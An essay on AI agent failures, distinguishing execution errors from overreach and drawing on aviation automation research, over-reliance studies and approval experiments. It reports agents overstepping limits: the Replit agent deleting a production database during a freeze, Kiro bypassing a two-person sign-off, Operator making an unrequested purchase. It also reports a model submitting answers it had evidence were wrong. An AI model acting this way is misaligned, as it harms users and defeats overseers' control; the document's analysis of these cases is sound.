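Many of the incidents reported in 2026 in which agents destroyed files look more like execution errors than overreach. In an execution error, an agent tries to do something its user has allowed and does something else by mistake. News reports tend to call agents that destroy files "rogue", which suggests overreach.

In September, a developer asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing stock-options data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer told it to work on copies and leave the live files alone. Ten of the 11 repair jobs went well. The last involved rebuilding a test copy that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding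 agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. It deleted about 55,550 files, when it should have deleted only about 7,300. This took just over 100 seconds, according to the headline of Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026).

The developer had expressly forbidden changes to the live files, so the result was outside what the developer had authorised. But the agent was trying to clear out a test copy, which the developer had allowed. A failure is an execution error if the user had allowed what the agent meant to do, and overreach if the user had not. Claude Code meant to clear only the test copy, so its failure was an execution error. Yue's agent meant to remove old emails and did remove them, so its failure was overreach.

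In two other cases, an agent deleted a user's home directory, apparently by accident. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook the directory for a temporary backup. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the cause was a variable collision, meaning that a program used one name for two different things.

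The case of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, is harder to classify. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that Claude deleted Baude's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, though Dropbox still had copies. Renumbering pages doesn't require deleting a syllabus. If the agent deleted the files by accident while replacing them with renumbered versions, it made an execution error, but if it decided they were clutter, it overreached. It blamed "carelessness", which suggests an accident, though an agent's explanation of its own behaviour isn't strong evidence.

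Overreach should be kept distinct from carelessness because the two call for different precautions. If every careless mistake counted as overreach, on the grounds that users never authorise careless deletion, the word would cover nearly every mistake and no longer pick out agents that take decisions belonging to their users. If Claude Code had asked "May I clear the old test copy?", the developer would probably have said yes and lost the files anyway. Checking for junctions would have prevented the deletion, and a remote backup, which Reddit commenters scolded the developer for not having, would have limited the damage. Yue's agent needed to stop and ask, and neither a check nor greater technical skill would have helped.

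AuthorizationBench doesn't separate deliberate overreach from execution errors, because its judge checks only whether a forbidden action took place. One of its 14 pressures is outdated documentation, which could lead an agent to do something forbidden while attempting something allowed. The 19.2% therefore probably includes some execution errors. Most of the other pressures, such as a tempting shortcut or a bystander's encouragement, give the agent a reason to take the forbidden action deliberately.

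## Automation surprise

Long before people delegated email to AI agents, airline pilots worked with machines that act on their own, and they often asked, "What is it doing now?" Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, call this an automation surprise, a term from a handbook chapter they had written with Charles Billings the year before. An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator didn't expect, or fails to do something they did, even though the system may be working exactly as its designers intended.

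Woods and Sarter found that surprises are most likely when the machine acts without having just been instructed to, its users have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives them weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Crews usually noticed a misunderstanding when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from their displays. By then they sometimes had little time to recover.

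### Mode errors

Many devices have modes, which are settings that change what an input does. On a keyboard, the A key normally types a lowercase letter, but it types a capital when Caps Lock is on. Someone who doesn't notice that Caps Lock is on may type their password as usual and get an error message. This is called a mode error because the person misjudges which mode is active and gives an input that would have been correct in another one.

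Woods and Sarter argue that a mode error is partly human and partly machine, because it requires both a user who has lost track of the current mode and a device that responds to the same input differently depending on the mode. The risk grows when the device can change modes by itself, since the user then has no action of their own to remember.

### The Interflug incident

On 11 February 1991, an Airbus A310 of the East German airline Interflug was approaching Moscow on autopilot with 109 people on board. Controllers told the crew to go around, meaning to abandon the landing and climb away. The pilots selected go-around mode and the autopilot began the climb. The captain thought the nose was too high and pushed the control column forward, believing this would disconnect the autopilot, but it stayed on.

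The control column moves the elevators, hinged surfaces at the back of the tailplane. The autopilot could also tilt the tailplane itself. The captain's push moved the elevators to lower the nose, while the autopilot, which was still flying the climb, tilted the tailplane to raise it. Once the aircraft reached the altitude the crew had selected, the same push did disconnect the autopilot, but the pilots didn't notice. The tailplane was still set to raise the nose, and the aircraft climbed almost vertically until it stalled, too slow for the wings to hold it up. Aviation Safety Network's *Incident Airbus A310-304 D-AOAC, Monday 11 February 1991* (2012), a user-submitted entry, gives a nose angle of 88 degrees and a speed of 30 knots. The aircraft stalled three more times before the crew regained control and landed with nobody hurt.

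Three years later, a similar conflict between pilots and autopilot killed 264 people on a China Airlines Airbus A300 at Nagoya, Japan, according to FlightGlobal. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996) explains that the first officer had triggered go-around mode by accident. The crew then engaged the autopilot, and the first officer kept pushing the column to continue the landing. Pushing with 15 kilograms of force would have disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but not in go-around mode. No alarm alerted the crew to the conflict.

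After similar incidents in 1985, 1989 and 1991, Airbus had recommended a modification in June 1993 that would make the push work in go-around mode too, except close to the ground. China Airlines planned to install it whenever a flight computer next needed repair, but none needed repair before the crash. The airline had used a report on the Moscow incident in its training, but the two pilots missed that training because they weren't yet flying the A300. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that routine training can only partly prepare crews for rare emergencies, and recommended design changes as well as better training.

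### How often pilots are surprised

Most surprises are much less dramatic. *Automation surprise*, by De Boer and Hurts, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each pilot has about three surprises a year, rarely with serious consequences. *Models of Automation Surprise*, by De Boer and Dekker (2017), used the same survey to compare two explanations. Parasuraman and Manzey had attributed surprises to complacency, arguing that pilots trust the automation too much and stop paying attention. Rankin, Woltjer and Field had argued that pilots constantly try to fit what they see to what they expect, and are surprised when the mismatch grows too large. In this second explanation, which is close to Woods and Sarter's view, the main cause is not knowing how the automation behaves in a particular situation.

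Of the 180 pilots who described a recent surprise, 59% said that it hadn't reduced their trust in the automation, and only 9% reported a large reduction. Most (89%) had noticed the surprise without help from an alarm or a colleague. De Boer and Dekker see both results as evidence against the complacency model. As they interpret it, the model predicts that one failure can sharply reduce trust and that a complacent pilot needs someone or something else to point out the problem.

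De Boer and Dekker's evidence about causes is weaker. Pilots could choose several causes, and 63% chose system malfunction, 24% wrong manual input and 19% lack of knowledge. De Boer and Dekker interpret the malfunctions mainly as misunderstandings, because aircraft systems seldom fail. That may be right, but it isn't what the pilots reported. The paper also lists excessive trust at only 12%, but that is a share of the 315 causes pilots chose. The 63% must be a share of the 180 surprises, since 63% of 315 is 198, more than the number of surprises. As a share of surprises, excessive trust comes to 21%, slightly more than lack of knowledge if the 19% uses the same base.

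So the pilots' answers don't clearly support ignorance over complacency as the explanation. Complacent pilots may also not realise they were complacent, and pilots can't report surprises they never noticed. The survey is better evidence that surprises are common and mostly harmless than of why they happen.

### Surprise, overreach and error

An action surprises users when they didn't expect it, regardless of whether they allowed it or the agent carried it out correctly. Overreach, execution errors and correct actions can therefore each be surprising or unsurprising. The table gives an example of each combination, including three incidents that *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) collected.

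| Action | The user is surprised | The user is not surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised and correct | A pilot programs a new approach, and the aircraft turns back towards the start of it | An agent finds the tuition deadline a student asked for |
| Execution error | Google's Antigravity agent deletes an entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache | An agent from the app-building service Lovable writes a faulty access check, and nobody notices before release |
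| Overreach | A journalist asks OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it buys a dozen for about $31 | Emily's agent deletes promotional emails, and she never opens the deleted folder |

A pilot in the Dutch survey knew exactly why the aircraft had turned back, but said that for "a fraction of a second you are still surprised". Lovable's mistake was far more serious, but surprised nobody at first. Its access check was reversed, so it let in unauthorized users and blocked authorized ones. The check went out in more than 170 applications, one of which exposed 18,697 user records.

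Users can also expect overreach. Someone whose agent has edited files outside the right folder five times will expect it to happen again, but that expectation doesn't give the agent permission. So a company can't prove that its agent stays within its authority by showing that users are seldom surprised. Surprise doesn't prove overreach either, since users can feel delegation regret about an action their own instructions allowed.

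### From cockpits to AI agents

All three of Woods and Sarter's conditions apply to AI agents, and users probably have larger gaps in their understanding than pilots do. Pilots train on a particular type of aircraft whose automation has fixed functions, and they can practise in a simulator. Most agent users have had no training, and they give the agent open-ended instructions that its designers never saw.

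Rushby's *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* presents a method for finding surprises in advance. It describes both the machine and the operator's idea of it as a finite set of states, with rules for moving between them. A computer can then search for every scenario in which the two diverge, and designers can change the machine or the training before anyone flies it. Nobody can write out such a set of states for an agent that accepts any request in everyday language.

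The method might still work for parts of the harness. Suppose an agent has one mode for proposing changes and another for making them. A user who thinks the agent will only propose changes may type "clean this up" and lose files. This is an ordinary mode error, and designers could look for it the same way they look for mode errors in cockpits.

An agent that infers more is also harder to predict, because its actions depend on the user's files and history as well as on the request. With the old interview recordings, whether the agent made four deletions or two depended on reminders the user may have forgotten. Even if every inference is correct, the user has more possible actions to anticipate.

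However, users usually care more about the result than the steps, and good inference can make the result easier to predict. In the failing checkout example, an agent that inferred it should check for earlier charges might surprise the user with the extra check, but each customer would pay only once, as the user expected. A short note explaining the check would prevent most of the remaining surprise.

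### What users can see, stop and undo

Wang and colleagues selected their 695 incidents from two public databases of reported AI failures and sorted them into 12 failure modes. An incident could belong to more than one. In 453 incidents, which the researchers call low autonomy, the user was involved in each action the AI system took. In the other 242, the system took the lead and the user only delegated, approved or watched. All 12 failure modes occurred in both groups.

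This is partly because the researchers developed broad categories from incidents at both levels. The most common, boundary violation, covers 261 incidents in which a system did more than the user understood they had delegated. These include both Operator's egg purchase and an image editor that lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a collection with more autonomous agents might have produced different categories. The counts also don't show how common each failure is in ordinary use, because they include only publicly reported incidents.

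Greater autonomy did change what users could do about a failure. In 60 incidents, the user could see the problem but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect, and 54 of these involved high autonomy. Wang and colleagues conclude that what users can know, stop and undo depends not just on the model but also on how a company or user deploys it, including its permissions and when a person is involved. For example, if Operator had only been able to report prices, the journalist would have received a list of prices.

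That example is convincing, but the researchers compared incidents involving different products and never ran the same model in two set-ups. AuthorizationBench ran GPT-5.6 Sol in more than one harness, and the model's rate of overreach varied between them. That result supports the researchers' conclusion for one kind of failure, though the benchmark didn't measure whether a user could have stopped or undone the action.

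### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, a company founder using Replit's coding agent declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. Wang and colleagues recount that the agent nevertheless ran destructive commands and deleted the company's live production database. The founder found out only afterwards. The agent reported, "I deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze".

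The deletion was both a surprise and an overreach. The founder had stated the limit clearly and more than once, so by the test of reasonable effort the misunderstanding wasn't the founder's fault. Wang and colleagues point out that a prohibition typed into a prompt is only one more instruction for the agent to weigh, and doesn't block any action. If the harness had blocked the agent from changing the database during the freeze, the limit would have held whether or not the model followed the instruction.

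### Observability and directability

Wang and colleagues analyse such failures using two terms from earlier research on automation. One is observability, which is how easily a user can work out what a system is doing from the information available. Woods and Sarter distinguish this from the data merely being recorded somewhere. A log with 10,000 lines may record every deletion, but a user is unlikely to find the important one in time. Woods and Sarter judge a display by whether it helps people notice things they weren't looking for. One user who asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photos had disappeared.

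Extra messages can make it harder to see what automation is doing. Woods and Sarter warn that a sound every time an aircraft's tailplane moves would distract pilots. They recommend a signal when the automation is having trouble or taking extreme action. Similarly, an AI agent could open files without notifying the user but alert them before deleting a thousand files.

Directability is the user's ability to steer a system while it works. Summer Yue had no such control over OpenClaw until she reached the computer it was running on. In other incidents, people also regained control only from outside the conversation. In one, an Alexa speaker began playing loud music at 2 am while its owner was away, and the owner couldn't stop it by phone. The neighbours called the police, who unplugged it.

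The Airbus modification improved directability by letting pilots disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode too by pushing the column, their natural reaction. An agent's harness could similarly halt all actions as soon as the user types "stop", without leaving the decision to the model. But users also need something between full delegation and shutdown. Woods and Sarter argue that people who can only take over completely lose the machine's help just when the work becomes difficult. For example, a user might want an agent to keep sorting email but stop deleting it.

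### Why approval isn't enough

A company could instead require the agent to get approval before any consequential action, but Wang and colleagues give several reasons this wouldn't prevent every failure. An agent may skip the approval step, or the step may not cover the action that matters. At one financial firm, someone tricked an agent into exporting 45,000 customer records with a request that looked like routine administration, and the system didn't require approval for the export. Reviewers can also become less careful and start approving everything.

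Skipped and missing steps are mainly reasons to build better checkpoints that the harness enforces and that cover more actions. A failure involving Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, is harder to fix that way. In December 2025, Kiro was working on a bug with elevated access inherited from an engineer, which let it bypass a checkpoint requiring two people to sign off on changes to live systems. It decided to delete and recreate the environment, which took one of Amazon's cloud services offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

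Even a checkpoint that nobody can bypass may not prevent harm. The Antigravity user had asked the agent to clear a project's cache and would presumably have approved the command without knowing that it would delete the whole partition. Approval also comes only from the user, though the action may harm other people. In another incident, an agent testing what it could do with a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and couldn't restore their place. The user's approval would not have made this fair to the other member.

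Wang and colleagues argue that deployments need limits on what an agent can reach and ways to reverse what it does, in addition to approval steps. Someone has to arrange these before the agent starts. At the company PocketOS, a coding agent doing a routine task used an access token issued for managing web domains. The token also allowed the agent to delete the company's production database and the backups stored with it, and the agent did so in about nine seconds.

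## Over-reliance and the habit of not checking

An approval step protects users only if they read what they approve. Many people stop reading once an agent has been right often enough, and sometimes that is sensible. If an agent has sorted the last 500 files correctly, someone who still opens every file is probably wasting time. Over-reliance means accepting a system's output or actions with less checking than its error rate warrants, so it can't be measured just by how little a person checks.

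Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". Lee and See (2004) give an example of each in *Trust in Automation*. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty didn't step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. By contrast, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

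Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. People can rely on an agent they don't trust, for instance when they have no time to check its work. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. It should also be specific, matching the system's ability at each function. An agent that always picks a good restaurant has earned trust in picking restaurants, but that is little evidence that it can safely empty a folder.

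Some researchers use a stricter definition. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, people over-rely whenever they accept incorrect advice. That makes sense in an experiment about spotting errors, but it is too strict for delegated work. Suppose an agent gets one restaurant booking in 100 wrong, a check takes a minute, and a wrong booking takes ten minutes to fix. Checking all 100 would take 100 minutes and save ten, so a user who skips the checks and gets a wrong booking hasn't over-relied on the agent.

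More generally, a check is worth making if *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the agent has made a mistake, *d* is the chance that the check would reveal it, *L* is the loss this would prevent, and *c* is the time or effort the check takes. With the same 1% error rate, a one-minute check that reliably prevents the loss of 100 hours of work is well worth making.

### Bainbridge's argument

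Reliable automation can make people worse at dealing with its failures. Bainbridge (1983) made this argument about industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to handle whatever goes wrong. Handling a fault takes practised skills, knowledge of how the process behaves, and a picture of its current state, all of which operators get by running the process themselves. When the automation runs it instead, they lose that practice, especially if it rarely fails. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

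Watching the automation doesn't make up for this. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Plants sometimes made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

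The argument only partly applies to agents. A pilot may have seconds to take over, but a developer whose agent has broken a program can usually stop the agent and spend a day reading the code. Slow reactions therefore matter less than lost knowledge. A study by Balepur and colleagues, cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), provides some evidence of that loss. Students using coding agents did better on the initial task but understood the code less well. Someone who doesn't understand the code is also less able to tell an agent what to do next, or to notice that it has misunderstood.

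### How good guesses can make mistakes costlier

An agent that infers intent well may encourage over-reliance in a way that an autopilot doesn't. If it keeps guessing correctly, its user comes to trust it, gives less detailed requests and checks its work less. The agent then has to guess more, and the user is less likely to catch a wrong guess before other work depends on it.

More mistakes could get through with a better agent if its user specifies less and checks less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent makes two guesses per task and gets 10% of them wrong, and that a careful user catches 80% of the mistakes. One mistake gets through in every 25 tasks. A better agent gets only 4% wrong, but its user now leaves it five guesses per task and catches only 30% of the mistakes, so one gets through in about every seven tasks. The time the user saves on writing and checking may still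 make this worthwhile if the mistakes are small, but not if one of them deletes a database.

Researchers have studied parts of this process separately, and there is reasonable evidence that trust grows with use, at least at first. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), a study of people writing with a language model, users' trust in the model rose by an average of 0.14 points per turn on a seven-point scale, while confidence in their own ability fell by 0.16. Most sessions were short, though, and longer use can have the opposite effect. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students through a project. Of those whose trust had risen after their first use, 48.6% trusted the assistant still more after the project, but 40.0% trusted it less, presumably in some cases because they had run into its mistakes.

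There is much less evidence that trust leads to shorter requests. In *PAIR* (2026), users of a conversational agent typed about 4.3% fewer characters per turn with each passing day, while rating the agent as slightly more helpful. Over two weeks, that rate would shorten messages by more than 40%. One participant deliberately opened conversations with as few words as possible, but another wrote less because the advice had become repetitive, which is closer to giving up than to trust. The agent was also built for emotional support, and people may write differently when they want a task done.

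A shorter request doesn't necessarily leave more to guess. "Book the usual" is as complete as a full address if the agent can see past reservations. To measure how much requests leave out, researchers would have to count missing requirements rather than characters. In real coding sessions, most users don't seem to have become vague. Baumann and colleagues found some "vague requesters", who leave decisions to the agent, but "expert nitpickers" outnumbered them even in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent does most of the programming. However, those figures describe types of session and don't show how the same person changes over months.

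Studies suggest that people check less as they gain experience. Anthropic's research on Claude Code, as reported in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without their approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% by 750 sessions. Part of the rise may be because people who disliked the tool probably stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions. In a survey of 107 software practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default.

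*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) compared earlier and later reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while the share of reviews asking for changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. The code may have improved, which would justify both shifts. Later reviews also took longer, though the extra time could have been spent waiting in a queue.

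Nobody appears to have tested whether all this leads to more serious mistakes. An experiment could give half the participants an assistant that guesses well and the other half an assistant that guesses badly, then switch everyone to the same assistant after a month. If the account is right, people who had the better assistant would leave out more requirements and miss more errors.

### What people approve

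Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest set of figures on approval. Users accepted 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work.

The 97% acceptance rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. If only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would accept 99.9% of them. The contrast with plans is more informative, because the same kind of user was evidently willing to reject those. Users can readily judge a plan because it describes what the agent thinks they want, while a permission prompt often shows a technical command whose purpose is unclear. Users also see far fewer plans. But people may reject a plan just because they have thought of something better, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they caught mistakes.

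Anthropic also ran an experiment in which the right answer was known. It gave coding tasks to 1,053 paid professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was using these figures to justify changing Claude Code so that it would no longer ask users to approve each action by default, so it had an interest in showing that people review actions poorly. The testers were also working in a study environment rather than on their own code, so they had less to lose from a bad command, but they knew they were being evaluated, which would tend to make them more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% is what one would expect if people get used to clicking, though testers who got through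 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Even if real users are three times as vigilant as these testers, they would still miss most such commands.

People can also approve too much when they have only a few decisions to make. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve each action let through 40.3% of these overreaching actions. Of these participants, 88.2% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, about a third allowed the agent to read private messages, and about a fifth let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Participants who had set rules in advance let through even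 more overreaching actions.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. A user who agrees to $12 travel insurance when asked has authorised it, even though the original task didn't include it. It is harder to explain as a change of mind a user's approval for the assistant to read someone's private messages to plan a trip. Since no real money or messages were involved, it is hard to know which approvals participants would have regretted.

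Putting more effort into checking doesn't always help. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose work contained silent defects, which produce no visible error. Participants ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed the fault, and some misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. In terms of the rule for when to check, they spent the effort *c* while *d*, the chance of finding the mistake, was close to zero. Such checks can be worse than none if they reassure the user.

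### Making people think first

Designers have tried to reduce over-reliance with cognitive forcing, which interrupts people so that they have to think before accepting an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others saw the advice only after committing to their own answer, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

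When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the three forcing designs. The effect was fairly small (*d* = 0.36, about a third of a standard deviation). With forcing, the share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, a larger effect (*d* = 0.66). But people with no AI found it 49% of the time, so even with forcing, bad advice left people worse off than no advice. The three designs did about equally well.

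Forcing brought no overall gain. Across all questions, participants identified the ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without. Since they did better with forcing when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right, probably because they rejected some good advice. People also found the forcing designs more complex, and tended to do best when the AI was wrong with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose its design by user ratings would probably drop the designs that best helped people avoid the AI's mistakes.

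These remedies are also awkward to use with agents. A 30-second wait is bearable once, but over 100 prompts it would add up to 50 minutes. Committing to an answer first works for a plate of food, but a user who has to decide which of 10,000 files to remove before seeing the agent's list has already done the agent's job. A lighter version, which nobody seems to have tried, might ask the user to estimate how many files should be removed. A user who estimated 50 would then have reason to suspect a list of 5,000.

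Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing functions on plans, which are closer to what agents produce. They gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI drew up a plan and wrote a draft based on it. The researchers planted an error in three of the five plans. Some participants answered questions about what the plan assumed, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

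According to the paper's abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. People given those questions accepted the fewest faulty plans, but the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the "what if" group, which accepted the most, and not in comparison with the group given no questions. The questions about assumptions didn't noticeably add to the mental effort of the task, so they may be worth another trial, but the experiment doesn't establish that they work better than no questions.

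Giving people more information hasn't clearly helped them spot errors either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants who got more detailed advice and explanations correctly decided whether to follow an AI in 66.9% of trials, up from 61.8%. They improved by agreeing with the AI more often, not by getting better at telling when it was wrong. The AI was right 75% of the time, so accepting all its advice would have beaten both scores. Across the experiment, participants rejected good advice about twice as often as bad advice. Telling such users to be more sceptical could easily make their decisions worse.

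Another approach focuses on the request instead of the result. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes experiments in which people writing stories with AI had to hold down the send button, or move a slider back and forth, to submit a short prompt. They wrote longer prompts and felt more strongly that the story was theirs. These results don't establish whether the extra words gave the AI information it needed. Longer requests help an agent only if the added words are relevant to the task, such as "keep the invoices", which might prevent the loss of the user's accounts.

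### If checking defeats the purpose

One could object that checking every step defeats the purpose of delegating, which is to save time and attention. One of the developers Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

The objection is a good argument against checking everything, but users can avoid over-reliance without doing that. *Looks Fine to Me* makes the same concession, and argues that users mainly need help recognising when the evidence they have can't support the conclusion they are about to draw. The rule for when to check lets a user ignore most of an agent's actions and concentrate on the few that could do serious or permanent damage. Many users already try to do this. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they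 didn't expect.

Selective checking depends on knowing which results to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's. Presumably the second system gave better signs of which results were doubtful. Selective checking is harder if the worst failures show no signs, and the experienced users Mittal and colleagues surveyed generally thought more serious failures were harder to notice.

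Sometimes there is no quick way to check an agent's work. If the only way to verify its summary of 40 contracts is to read all 40, the user has to either read them or accept the risk of a mistake. Accepting the risk is reasonable when the user only wants a rough idea of what the contracts contain, but not when they are deciding whether to sue. For that decision, an agent that can point to the clause behind each claim would be more useful than one that is slightly more accurate.

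Because human attention is limited, a user deserves less blame for approving something harmful after dozens of permission prompts, and a company that has measured how quickly attention fades can't claim it didn't know about the problem. The user's click still formally gives permission, but it is poor evidence that they understood what they were permitting.

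## Asking the user instead of guessing

Horvitz proposed in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) that software should choose between acting, asking and doing nothing by comparing the expected value of each, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

In a simple version, a correct action is worth 1 and doing nothing is worth 0. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action, *L* the loss if the agent takes it when they don't want it, and *c* the burden of asking on the user's time and attention. Acting is then worth *p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*. An agent that asks will act only if the user says yes, so it still gets the value of a correct action with probability *p* but avoids the loss. Asking is therefore worth *p* − *c*.

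Asking is therefore better than acting when *p* is below 1 − *c*/*L*, and better than doing nothing when *p* is above *c*. If *c* is 0.2 and *L* is 1, the agent should ask when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8. If *L* is 20 instead, it should ask when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.99.

Suppose the agent cleaning up the Downloads folder is 90% sure that the user no longer needs an old installer. Moving it to the Trash by mistake does little harm, so *L* might be 1. Acting is then worth 0.8 and asking 0.7, so the agent should move the file. If the agent would delete the file permanently instead and *L* is 20, acting is worth −1.1 and asking is still worth 0.7, so it should ask. The lower limit stays at 0.2 because an agent that asks first avoids the loss however large it is. Below that limit the question isn't worth the interruption, so an agent with no sign that the user wants their music deleted shouldn't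 bring it up.

### Missing facts and missing permission

*AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use apps, has examples of both clarifying questions and permission requests. In one, a user asks an agent to "return the shirt I bought last week", but the agent finds several recent shirts and has to ask which one. In another, the user has told the agent to confirm a purchase if the price has gone up. If it has, the agent needs the user's approval, even though it's clear what to buy and how to buy it.

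The calculation above fits a permission request, because a "no" leaves the agent with nothing to do. A clarifying question is worth more, because the answer also lets the agent act correctly when its best guess was wrong. If the agent asks which shirt to return, it will return the right one whatever the answer, so asking is worth 1 − *c*. Asking is therefore better than acting on the best guess when *p* is below 1 − *c*/(1 + *L*). With *c* at 0.2 and *L* at 1, the agent should ask unless it is at least 90% sure, compared with 80% for the permission request.

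An expected-value calculation also can't determine whether an agent has permission. At 99.5% certainty, the calculation favours permanently deleting the installer without asking, even if the agent isn't authorised to delete it permanently. The calculation is more useful when the agent has permission and is deciding whether to check anyway.

### What the calculation leaves out

The simple version assumes that users always answer correctly. But Yan's participants approved about 40% of overreaching actions when they reviewed every action. If users approve unwanted actions at that rate, and *L* is 20 and *c* is 0.2, asking is the best choice only when *p* is between about 0.91 and 0.98. Below 0.91, the agent should neither act nor ask, because asking carries a substantial risk that the user will approve the action by mistake.

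Each question can also make the next answer worse. In Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command, testers refused the command less often after dozens of prompts. An agent that weighs each question separately, with the same *c* every time, will ask too many. The agent may also not know *c*, because some users will happily answer five questions and others will abandon the task after one. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) addresses this by training assistants with simulated users whose patience is limited and unknown to the assistant.

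The timing of a question also matters. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming steps during a task to confirming everything at the end. A "no" at the end is likely to waste more finished work.

A clarifying question can do harm even when the user answers it correctly. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of these questions in conversations with language models, found that users can feel better understood and become more willing to accept an answer that still has problems. The effect was particularly strong for the smaller decisions involved in the clarification. Someone who has just told a travel assistant their budget and dates may be less inclined to check whether the hotel is near the conference.

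### Whether agents notice what is missing

An agent can't decide whether to ask a question unless it notices that something is missing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this on 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. They started with tasks that leading models could already solve, then removed, blurred or contradicted three to five necessary pieces of information in each. One query, for example, asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Agents could ask a simulated colleague, a language model that supplied a missing piece if the question was specific enough and otherwise replied "irrelevant question".

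The researchers gave each agent three attempts at a task and counted it as solved if any of them succeeded:

| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, agent had to ask | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, agent had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
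| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14.0% of the missing pieces of information in the database tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61.2%, but nearly half its questions were irrelevant. In 8 of 20 database runs in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up, Claude also submitted an answer despite its doubts and explicit evidence that the answer was wrong.

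These models are now well behind the leaders. In the standings on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page on 5 December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 has 77.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3%, about half of Fable 5.2's score. It scored only 24% in the paper, so the standings aren't directly comparable with the paper's results. The tasks are almost impossible to solve without the hidden information, so the leading agents must now be asking for most of what they need.

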